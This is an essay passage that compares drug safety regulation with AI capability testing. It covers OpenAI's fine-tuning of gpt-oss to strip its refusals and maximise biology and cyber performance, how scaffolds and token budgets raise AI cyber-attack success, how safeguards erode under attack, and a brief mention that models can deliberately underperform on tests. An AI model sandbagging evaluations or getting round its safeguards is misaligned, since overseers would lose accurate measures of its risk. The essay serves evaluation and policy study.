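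The company first finds out whether the drug acts on the brain. If it does, researchers check whether animals respond to it as they do to known drugs of abuse. When those studies raise concern, or when people in ordinary trials report euphoria, the company usually has to run a study with experienced recreational drug users under medical supervision. The study compares their responses to the new drug, a placebo, and a known drug of abuse. Researchers normally include doses two or three times the highest proposed treatment dose, if that is safe.

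When researchers test whether a drug works, they start by assuming that it doesn't, and the company has to produce evidence against that assumption. In an abuse study, the FDA wants them to start by assuming that the new drug is about as open to abuse as the known one, so a small or careless study will fail to clear it. Careless AI testing usually has the opposite effect, because a tester who makes little effort to find a dangerous ability will probably miss it, and the model will look safer than it is.

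The results determine the information about abuse on the drug's label. They also influence the drug's legal schedule, which sets how strictly the law controls it. Companies can add reports of abuse from countries where the drug is already sold, but the FDA does not accept these reports as a substitute for a thorough assessment before the application.

Manufacturers design some opioid pills to be hard to tamper with, and this protection is a closer equivalent to an AI model's safeguards. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) recommends that companies attack their own product in the laboratory. Staff try simple and then more sophisticated methods until the protection fails, and they record how much effort it took. They may consult people who have abused prescription opioids. They should also consider whether blocking one form of abuse would push users towards a more dangerous one.

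A product that does well in these tests can still be abused. The FDA uses "abuse-deterrent" to mean only that the risk of abuse is lower than it would otherwise be, and as of 2015 no such technology had proved successful against the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact pills. Drug regulators therefore use surveillance as well as testing, and the FDA describes studies after approval to find out whether abuse has fallen.

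### What 3,000 failed attempts show

A tester who tries 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fails every time seems to have strong evidence that the model is safe. Statisticians have a simple rule for judging such evidence.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability of a harm that never occurred in a clinical trial. If a drug harms each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a trial without a single case would be very unlikely, so such a trial is evidence against large values of *p*. By convention, researchers reject any value that would give the result they saw less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is very close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on *p*. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none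 of them has liver failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000.

The rule works for drugs to the extent that trial patients resemble the people who later take the drug. Testers who try to misuse a model are sampling methods of misuse. Their 3,000 failures show that further attempts of the same kinds would probably succeed less than once in 1,000 tries, but that limit doesn't apply to a method invented next year, because the sample didn't include it.

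If the new method works half the time and accounts for 1% of all attempts, the overall success rate is at least 0.5%, five times the supposed maximum. The method's share will probably grow, because other people can copy the method. People who want to misuse a model look for whatever works, whereas patients do not look for the conditions under which a drug will injure them.

The 3,000 attempts may also be weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials. If testers made 100 attempts with each of 30 methods, and each method either works on this model or does not, they have in effect run 30 trials. The bound is then 3/30, so as many as 10% of such methods might work. Even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 offers little protection against a persistent user, who would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 independent attempts.

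Testers have to look for stronger methods than most users would have, starting with the ones a capable attacker would choose, because more attempts with the same methods will not solve this problem.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI looked for the limits of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it in 2025. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and then to get better at something harmful.

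In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker by using OpenAI's best training methods to make the larger version of gpt-oss stop refusing requests and do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improving AI, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous there.

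The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Tests | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
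| OpenAI's own biology tests | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the others; generally the best of the open-weight models |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside group | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
| Cybersecurity competition problems | Below o3; gains from the extra training too small to distinguish from chance |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, for this model or for o3 |

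The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better web browsing, but the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed those tasks for general reasons, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on somebody else's live network.

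OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the original model.

The study is much better evidence of what a determined attacker could do than a refusal rate would have been, but its worst case is the worst that one team could produce in 2025. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's limits. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds, although earlier research had found that more elaborate ones improve performance. Someone might also get more out of the model by training it on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out.

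The failures on simulated networks are also outdated as evidence about today's strongest models. Riegler and colleagues report that in 2026 an Anthropic model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Riegler and colleagues object that a developer's test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. That objection therefore applies even to a test as thorough as this one. They add that some models can deliberately underperform on tests. Training a model for the task, as OpenAI did, may reduce that problem, but the result is still only a lower bound.

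Testing before release can justify withholding a model even if it sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. If testers get dangerous help from the model, the developer knows that other people can too, and needs no further research to justify holding it back. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, so the developer needs to leave a margin for capabilities the testers may have missed.

### How large a margin?

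Suppose a company considers a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and its testers can get a new model to score at most 45. Suppose also that better prompts and scaffolds have been adding about 10 points a year to similar models. If the company runs the model on its own servers and repeats the test every six months, it needs a margin of 5 points, which brings the total to 50, so it can release the model. Publishing the weights for people to use over three years would require a margin of 30 points. That would bring the total to 75, so the company should not publish them.

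The model and the test are the same in both cases, but the company can restrict its own service when a new test gives a worse result, while it cannot take back downloaded weights. The calculation also depends heavily on the forecast of 10 points a year, and one unexpected improvement could use up the whole margin.

Stelling and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks describe how each company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers graded each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100%. One criterion covers how the company allows for later enhancements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds. A company can meet this criterion by explaining how its tests include such enhancements, or by stating a margin and justifying its size with forecasts. The margin should also reflect the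 type of model, because users can often improve a reasoning model by giving it more computing time.

| What the framework should cover | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Trying as hard as a real attacker to draw out abilities | 90% (OpenAI) | 5 of 12 |
| Repeating tests at set intervals | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| Allowing for later enhancements | 50% (Anthropic, Microsoft) | 7 of 12 |
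| Tracking outside changes that raise the risk | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |

Anthropic scored 50% on one criterion because it counts widely available enhancements when it judges what a model can do. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months, partly to see what fine-tuning and new tools had added. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

These grades measure written promises at the end of 2025, and a company may do more than it promises. The graders did not count research papers or model cards, so the gpt-oss study could not improve OpenAI's 25% grade for later enhancements. They also did not judge whether a promised procedure was any good. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had graded. Still, outsiders cannot check a margin that a company has not published, and most of these companies had published almost nothing about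 theirs.

### Useful products and unclear standards

Testing for the worst case may keep useful products off the market. A model that can find flaws in software will help many programmers repair them, and a model that is good at virology will help vaccine developers, but a worst-case test measures only what the most harmful user could do. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics of an FDA for AI quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AI Now itself accepts that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition between drug companies.

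But drug regulators approve opioids, which people can abuse, because patients in pain need them, and use the results of abuse studies to decide on warnings and controls. The FDA even wants opioids without abuse-deterrent properties to remain available, because some patients, including some in hospice care, cannot swallow pills and need a drug they can take crushed or in solution. An AI developer could likewise offer a model's riskiest abilities only to customers it has checked. This answers much of the objection for a model on the developer's own servers, but very little of it for an open-weight model.

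Developers can also ask how much a model adds to what people can already do, since withholding it protects nobody if they can download an equally capable one. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as the version it planned to release. But ten companies could each release a model slightly better than the last and together cross a dangerous level without any of them adding much. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

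In July 2026, after the government had suspended and then restored access to two Anthropic models, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the secrecy of the process. Companies had submitted models for evaluation, withheld them and released them again, but nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It fears that officials could use such a system to punish companies they dislike, and that companies would have no clear way to appeal.

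Cato opposes an FDA for AI because it thinks such an agency would be slow and open to political pressure. Yet it considers the FDA itself better than the current arrangement in one respect, because the agency must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined. It wants Congress to set similar limits for AI, covering only significant risks.

This is a criticism of how the government has used tests, and supporters of worst-case testing can accept most of it. Their proposal needs a danger level that everyone knows in advance, because the margin is measured from that level. Companies have not supplied one either. Stelling and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less for defining danger levels in numbers, and that many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful. There are good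 reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a company could train a model to do well on them and some would help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to the score that would stop a release, the size of the margin, or how a company can challenge the result.

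## Whether a drug's effects are as fixed as its molecule

AI developers need a safety margin for uses they did not test. The main objection to copying drug surveillance assumes that drug companies hardly need one. A drug's molecule stays the same, but its effect on a person also depends on the dose, the person's body and whatever else the person takes. Pharmacologists have an equation that separates the molecule's contribution from that of its surroundings.

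### An equation for drug and tissue

Only a drug's structure, meaning which atoms it has and how they are joined, depends on the molecule alone. Many drugs work by attaching to a receptor, a protein through which a cell responds to chemical messages. How tightly a drug attaches, called its affinity, depends on both the drug and the receptor. The strength of the response also depends on the tissue, because tissues differ in how many receptors they have and in what their cells do once a drug has occupied some of those receptors.

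Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, described this for agonists, which are drugs that switch a receptor on. In its simplest form, with a slope of 1, their equation is:

E/Eₘ = τA / (K_A + A + τA)

| Symbol | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Concentration of the drug at the receptor | Dose, route, the patient's metabolism, other drugs |
| K_A | Concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors | Drug and receptor |
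| E | Response at concentration A | All the other quantities |
| Eₘ | Largest response the tissue can give | Tissue |
| τ (tau) | How effectively the drug produces a response in this tissue | Drug and tissue |

The equation combines two steps. If R₀ is the total concentration of receptors, the concentration of occupied receptors is [AR] = R₀A/(K_A + A), which rises with the dose and levels off as the receptors fill up. The response rises and levels off in the same way as [AR] increases, so E = Eₘ[AR]/(K_E + [AR]), where K_E is the concentration of occupied receptors that gives half the largest response, Eₘ. Black and Leff defined τ as R₀/K_E. Substituting the expression for [AR] into the one for E gives the equation above.

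Suppose the same drug reaches two tissues at the same concentration, K_A, so that it occupies half the receptors in each. The equation reduces to τ/(2 + τ). A tissue with τ = 0.5 gives 20% of its maximum response, and one with τ = 10 gives 83%. Raising the dose would not remove the difference, because the drug can never produce more than τ/(1 + τ) of a tissue's maximum response, which is 33% for the first tissue and 91% for the second.

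Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019), in *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*, measured something very close to this. They made five lines of hamster cells that carried different amounts of the same receptor, exposed them to the drug carbachol, and estimated τ for each line from the cells' responses. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the equation to their estimates.

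| Receptors (picomoles per mg of protein) | τ for carbachol | Calculated response at A = K_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.52 | 21% |
| 1.82 | 1.08 | 35% |
| 2.52 | 1.50 | 43% |
| 5.40 | 3.22 | 62% |
| 11.4 | 6.75 | 77% |

The number of receptors rose 13-fold from the first line to the last, and so did τ, while the affinity measured in binding tests hardly changed. The molecule still made a difference, because pilocarpine, a weaker drug, had a lower τ than carbachol in all five lines, even though the size of both drugs' effects varied.

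The choice of test affected the results too. In one cell line, carbachol could produce about 61% of the maximum response on one measure and pilocarpine about 43%. When the researchers measured calcium inside the cells instead, the figures were 97% and 95%, so the two drugs looked almost equally strong.

These were engineered cells, and real response curves are often steeper or flatter than the simple equation allows. Pharmacologists usually add an exponent to fit them, but *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model* (Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík, 2023) showed that the usual way of adding it can give misleading values of τ, and recommends a different one. Temperature and the receptor's surroundings can also change affinity, so it is less constant than the table of symbols suggests. None of this changes the basic result that the same molecule at the same concentration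 can have a weak effect in one tissue and a strong one in another.

### The same drug in different bodies

The same dose can also produce very different concentrations of a drug in different patients. The liver turns codeine, a painkiller, into morphine, and some people inherit a liver that makes much more morphine than usual. In *Codeine use in certain children after tonsillectomy and/or adenoidectomy* (2012), the FDA announced that it was reviewing reports of children who had died or become seriously ill after taking codeine following throat surgery. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, reported the agency's estimate that one to seven in every 100 children have this trait. The estimate was 1–2% for northern European children and 29% for Ethiopian children, so trials of the same tablets in these two groups could have given very different impressions of their safety.

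A drug can have opposite effects in two tissues. Tamoxifen treats breast cancer by blocking the receptor for oestrogen, a hormone that helps some tumours grow. But it activates the same receptor in the lining of the womb, and *Molecular mechanisms of tamoxifen-associated endometrial cancer* suggests that it does so because the receptor recruits different helper proteins there. *Tamoxifen and Endometrial Cancer* (Emons, Mustea and Tempfer, 2020) reports that taking the drug for more than two years raises the risk of cancer of the womb lining. Tamoxifen can also treat some advanced cancers of the same tissue.

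A person's response to a drug can also change with use. *Modeling buprenorphine reduction of fentanyl-induced respiratory depression* compared long-term opioid users with people new to opioids, and found the long-term users 3.3 times less sensitive to fentanyl's effect on breathing. The study also estimated how strongly buprenorphine, another opioid, affects breathing. On a scale where fentanyl scored 1 in both groups, buprenorphine scored 0.8 in people new to opioids and 0.5 in long-term users. For pain relief, however, doctors now widely accept that buprenorphine works like a full-strength opioid, according to the review *Buprenorphine*, although it needs to occupy only 5–10% of the relevant receptors.

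A drug label deals with this variety by stating the dose, the route, other medicines to avoid, and the patients who should not take the drug. Regulators therefore approve a molecule for use under certain conditions, which people do not always follow.

### Loperamide at doses nobody recommended

Loperamide, the active ingredient of Imodium, treats diarrhoea by acting on opioid receptors in the gut. At normal doses very little of it reaches the brain, and Americans can buy it without a prescription. In June 2016, almost 40 years after first approving it, the FDA (2016) warned that high doses could cause dangerous heart rhythms and death. A search of FAERS up to December 2015 had found 48 cases of serious heart problems, 10 of them fatal. More than half of the 48 were reported after 2010.

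In 22 of the 48 cases, the patient was abusing loperamide. *Adverse event detection using the FDA post-marketing drug safety surveillance system* (2017), which covers the same cases, reports that 13 of these patients wanted euphoria or pain relief and nine were trying to prevent opioid withdrawal. So some people who took loperamide in a way its maker never intended were treating themselves for an illness.

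Loperamide had always been able to disturb the heart, but people who followed the label had far too little of it in their blood for that. Lu, Damiano and colleagues (2023) tested it on cells, rabbit heart tissue and guinea pigs in *The Potential Mechanisms behind Loperamide-Induced Cardiac Arrhythmias*. One of the electrical channels that control the heartbeat lost half its current when the drug's concentration was about 1,560 times the level of free drug in the blood after the highest recommended dose. Lu and colleagues worked for Janssen, which makes loperamide, and four measurements from other studies put the figure lower, at roughly 130 to 350 times. Even the lowest figure leaves a wide margin, but some users exceeded it.

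Misuse doesn't explain every report. Seventeen of the 48 people had taken loperamide for diarrhoea, and 11 of those had taken recommended doses. Some people on recommended doses were also using a medicine that raises loperamide levels in the blood, which increases A in the equation without changing the dose. Other cases may have been unrelated to the drug. The evidence that loperamide can cause heart problems is still good, because 17 patients improved when they stopped taking it and in five the problem came back when they started again.

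After the warning, the FDA (2018) was still receiving reports of deaths, so it began working with manufacturers to sell loperamide in single-dose packaging, with fewer doses in each package. Patel, Rine and colleagues (2023), in *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022*, found that serious outcomes rose from 0.05 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 0.11 in 2017 and fell to 0.04 by 2022. They think the FDA's measures "may have contributed" to the fall. The rate was still high the year after the first warning, so the timing fits the packaging limits better than the warning. But the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the limits.

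### When the product did change: epoetin alfa

Loperamide caused new harm without any change to the product. Epoetin alfa caused new harm after its manufacturer changed the product, though not the active substance. Epoetin alfa is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells, and doctors give it to people whose kidneys are failing. In rare cases, a patient's immune system makes antibodies against the drug that also block the patient's own hormone, and the marrow almost stops making red cells. Patients with this illness, called pure red cell aplasia, depend on blood transfusions. *Pure red-cell aplasia and antierythropoietin antibodies in patients treated with recombinant erythropoietin* (2002) described 13 patients whom its authors had identified within three years.

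Most cases involved Eprex, a brand of epoetin alfa sold in Europe and Canada. Its European formulation had contained albumin, a protein from human blood. Northwestern University's *System Helps Curb Severe Anemia* (2004) attributes a 1998 change in the formulation to concern that the albumin could transmit a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Cases began to rise that year, apparently because of the change, and peaked in 2001 in France, England and Spain and in 2002 in Canada.

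*Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* collects estimates of the illness's rate among kidney patients from 1998 to 2003. They range from 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years for Eprex, and from 0.06 to 0.2 for Epogen and Procrit, which also contain epoetin alfa. Even at the highest rate, a trial that followed 1,000 people for six months would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including a case. A database that recorded only the name of the active substance would have combined the brands and made the rise harder to see.

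Researchers have proposed more than one cause. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes a theory that polysorbate 80, an ingredient of the new formulation, drew substances out of the syringes' rubber stoppers that provoked the immune system. Another theory is that the new formulation was less stable in heat. How doctors gave the drug also mattered. Northwestern University reports that doctors in countries with many cases had injected the new formulation under the skin of dialysis patients, while doctors in countries without cases had injected it into a vein. No cases occurred in cancer patients, although many of them take epoetin. The illness became rare after the manufacturer changed Eprex again and regulators issued new safety guidance.

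Eprex resembles an AI product whose developer changes the software around a model but keeps the weights and the name. This parallel is an inference, and it is limited because the maker of Eprex knew when it had changed the formulation and could tell regulators, whereas an AI developer's customers can change the software around a model without telling anyone.

### Antibiotics and bacteria that adapt

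An antibiotic can stop working while its molecule, formulation and dose stay the same. When it kills most of the bacteria in an infection, any resistant ones survive and multiply, and they can spread to other people. The Pan American Health Organization's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) gives WHO's estimate that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotic treatment. More than 40% of *E. coli* worldwide now resist third-generation cephalosporins, the first-choice drugs for serious infections with that species. Wang (2025), under the same title, reported that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and antibiotic that WHO monitors. The average annual increase was 5–15%.

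Health agencies monitor resistance differently from other drug problems. Doctors report suspected side effects, but nobody knows exactly how many patients took the drug without harm. For resistance, laboratories test bacteria from patients and count how many survive each antibiotic, so WHO can calculate a rate and follow it from year to year. But PAHO says that 48% of countries sent no data for 2023, and that about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable figures. Despite these gaps, the system shows that medicine already has a way to monitor products whose effects keep changing, by measuring those effects repeatedly. The closest equivalent for AI would be to repeat capability tests on models already in use.

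Antibiotics lose power over time, so they may be a better comparison for a model's safeguards than for its growing capabilities. An unchanged safeguard can fail as people find ways around it, just as the same antibiotic fails as bacteria evolve. However, attackers can study a safeguard and plan how to defeat it, whereas bacteria adapt through chance mutations.

### How the two kinds of product differ

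A released model's weights can be as fixed as a drug's molecule, and both drugs and models can have new effects under new conditions of use. Because drugs' effects aren't fixed either, the objection to copying drug surveillance has to rest on how drugs and models differ in practice. None of the drug studies measured those differences, so the comparison that follows is an inference from these cases and from how AI models work.

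Drugs and language models can both be used under far too many conditions for anyone to test them all. If patients might take any of 1,000 other medicines, there are about 500,000 ways to combine a new drug with two of them, before counting differences in dose, genes and illness. A ten-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms, though nearly all are gibberish.

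How many conditions there are probably matters less than whether they existed when the drug or model was tested. A laboratory could in principle have found loperamide's danger to the heart in 1976, because people could already have taken too much of it and the human heart has not changed since. An AI developer, however, cannot test its model with a tool that nobody has written yet. New conditions sometimes arise for drugs too, such as a resistant bacterium or a newly approved medicine that interacts with them, but for most drugs this happens slowly.

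Pharmacologists can also predict the effects of changed conditions better than AI developers can. In Black and Leff's equation, raising τ from 10 to 100 increases a drug's greatest possible effect only from 91% to 99% of what the tissue can do. That ceiling applies to one response in one tissue, so researchers studying loperamide in the gut could not have used it to predict the drug's effects on the heart. But the equation does let researchers estimate a whole curve from a few measurements. AI developers have no equally well-established equation for how much a better scaffold will add, so they have to rely on measured growth in the capabilities of existing models.

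AI users can search for new effects much more easily than drug researchers can. Testing a drug in people takes volunteers and time, and researchers cannot ethically give volunteers doses that might kill them. Lu and colleagues could use animals and simulated heart cells, but they were investigating a harm that doctors had already reported. Someone with an AI model can have it attempt a task thousands of times, and where a program can check the answers, software can do most of the searching.

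Developers also benefit from how easy it is to search a model for capabilities. OpenAI could train gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and study the result without hurting anyone, whereas a drug company could not run an equivalent test on human volunteers. After release, though, all the model's users can search too, and they may find capabilities that the developer's team missed.

Successful discoveries also spread faster with AI models than with drugs. *Is there such a thing as a 'lope' dope?* notes that detailed advice about the recreational use of loperamide is easy to find online. But everyone who follows such advice has to obtain the drug and risk their own health, and the effects vary from person to person. Serious loperamide cases in the United States took years to peak. A user can copy someone else's AI scaffold in minutes and, with the same model and tools, get similar results.

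The sharpest difference is in who can alter the product. Patients can change how much of a drug they take and what they take with it, but hardly any can change the molecule, which takes a chemist. Illicit chemists do make altered versions of known drugs, and these are among the new psychoactive substances that health agencies try to track. People who use a model on its developer's servers are similarly limited, unless the developer offers fine-tuning. But anyone with some technical skill and a rented computer can alter an open-weight model and give away as many copies as they like.

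## How much a model's capabilities grow while its weights stay the same

Researchers have measured how much existing models improve with better scaffolds and larger computing budgets. The gains range from close to zero to very large, depending largely on the task, even for the same models with the same additional computing time.

### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Models generally do better when they are trained with more compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 40% on a test, and 55% when it has a web browser. Let *C′* be the training compute that a similar model would need to score 55%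 without the browser. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. If *C′* is five times *C*, the browser raised the score on this test as much as five times the training compute would have.

They could rarely calculate *C′* exactly, but they could often find a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain from the tools on those tests was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20.

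Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Computing per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web browser for answering questions | Over 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
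| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent program, on a coding test | Over 10 | None | About 80 times as much |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One estimate at the time put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Many more organisations could afford to improve a leading model than the very few that could afford to train one.

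Davidson and colleagues reviewed other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general pattern. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the tests where it works, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on a random task. The unit can also be misleading. A gain of 13 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 13 times the training, because extra training improves a model at almost everything, while a browser helps mainly with looking things up.

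The figures are also three years old, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their products. They now train models to reason at length before answering, so a user who asks for step-by-step reasoning presumably gains less from it than in 2023. The review did not determine how much several techniques would add when combined, or whether the gains would grow or shrink in larger models. More recent experiments have partly answered the question about larger models.

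### Longer attempts at the same task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, and the security company Irregular studied what happens when an agent can work for much longer than usual. Testers normally stop an agent after a set number of tokens or turns (rounds of action and response) to keep costs down. Until late 2025 this limit made little difference, because most models soon lost track of what they were doing.

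AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes the experiment, in which AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier part of a long attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models made better use of the extra tokens than the older ones.

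AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a rise of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), or about 5.4 points per doubling.

On the same curve, going from 30% to 60% would take about 5.6 more doublings, or roughly 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so at the same rate, one of these attempts would cost nearly $500. This extrapolates well beyond anything AISI tested, but it suggests that this kind of growth becomes expensive rather than stopping. If token prices halve, someone can double the token budget for the same money and gain 5.4 points, even if nobody has improved the model or the scaffold.

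A user could also split 50 million tokens into 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, far more often than the single long attempt. AISI's late successes suggest that this assumption doesn't hold for real tasks. An average of 5% can come from a few tasks that the model often solves and many that it never solves in 2 million tokens, however many times it tries.

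AISI has also built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for agents to attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

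New weights made a bigger difference than extra tokens. Over eighteen months, the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 of 32 for GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run at any budget completed 22. On a second range, which simulated an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

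AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures this effect with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on its cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated rate of progress among models released over the preceding year was also about 60% higher at the larger limit.

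### Where extra tokens help and where they don't

These results all concern cybersecurity, except the finding that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI said in its first study that they might not carry over to other fields. It added that results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested the growth might not continue for all software engineering tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, tested this directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the paper behind much of what AISI published in July.

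The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and ran them on five tests outside cybersecurity. They added earlier results from two cyber tests, for a total of seven tests and twelve models. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task and got credit if any of them was correct. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

The table compares the largest budget that other testers typically use with the largest that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

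| Test | Subject | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
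| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

On TerminalBench, the models gained almost as much per doubling of the token budget as on FrontierMath. Their total gain was small because the budget rose by less than half, and all six were still improving when they reached the limit. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench stayed close to flat over the budgets compared, even though the models had more than 600 times as many tokens as usual on HealthBench. These figures are averages across models whose results differed widely, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

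So METR's doubts about software were partly justified. Some software tasks benefit from very large budgets, while on others this method has already produced most of the gains it can. In cybersecurity, all ten models that AISI had run on its set of short tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues think this is probably because some tasks give a model a way to use the extra time. It can run a program, see it fail and try something else, but it can't test its answers this way in a conversation with a patient. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the model found out which were wrong and 9.3 points when it did not. Attackers often get this feedback without extra work, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. Somebody using a model's advice to grow a dangerous organism would usually need a laboratory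 to find out whether the advice was right, so the cyber results probably overstate how much additional tokens alone would help with that task.

Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. A developer that bases its safety margin on how much earlier models improved after release may therefore set the margin too small, because a new model may gain more from the same increase in tokens.

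### Better scaffolds

A user can get a large improvement by changing the scaffold, without making the attempt longer. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu et al., 2026) presents AgentFlow, a program that designs scaffolds automatically. AgentFlow represents a scaffold as a diagram of the agents, their prompts and tools, and how they pass on information. It runs the design, uses errors and other signals from the target software to work out which part of the design failed, rewrites that part, and tries again.

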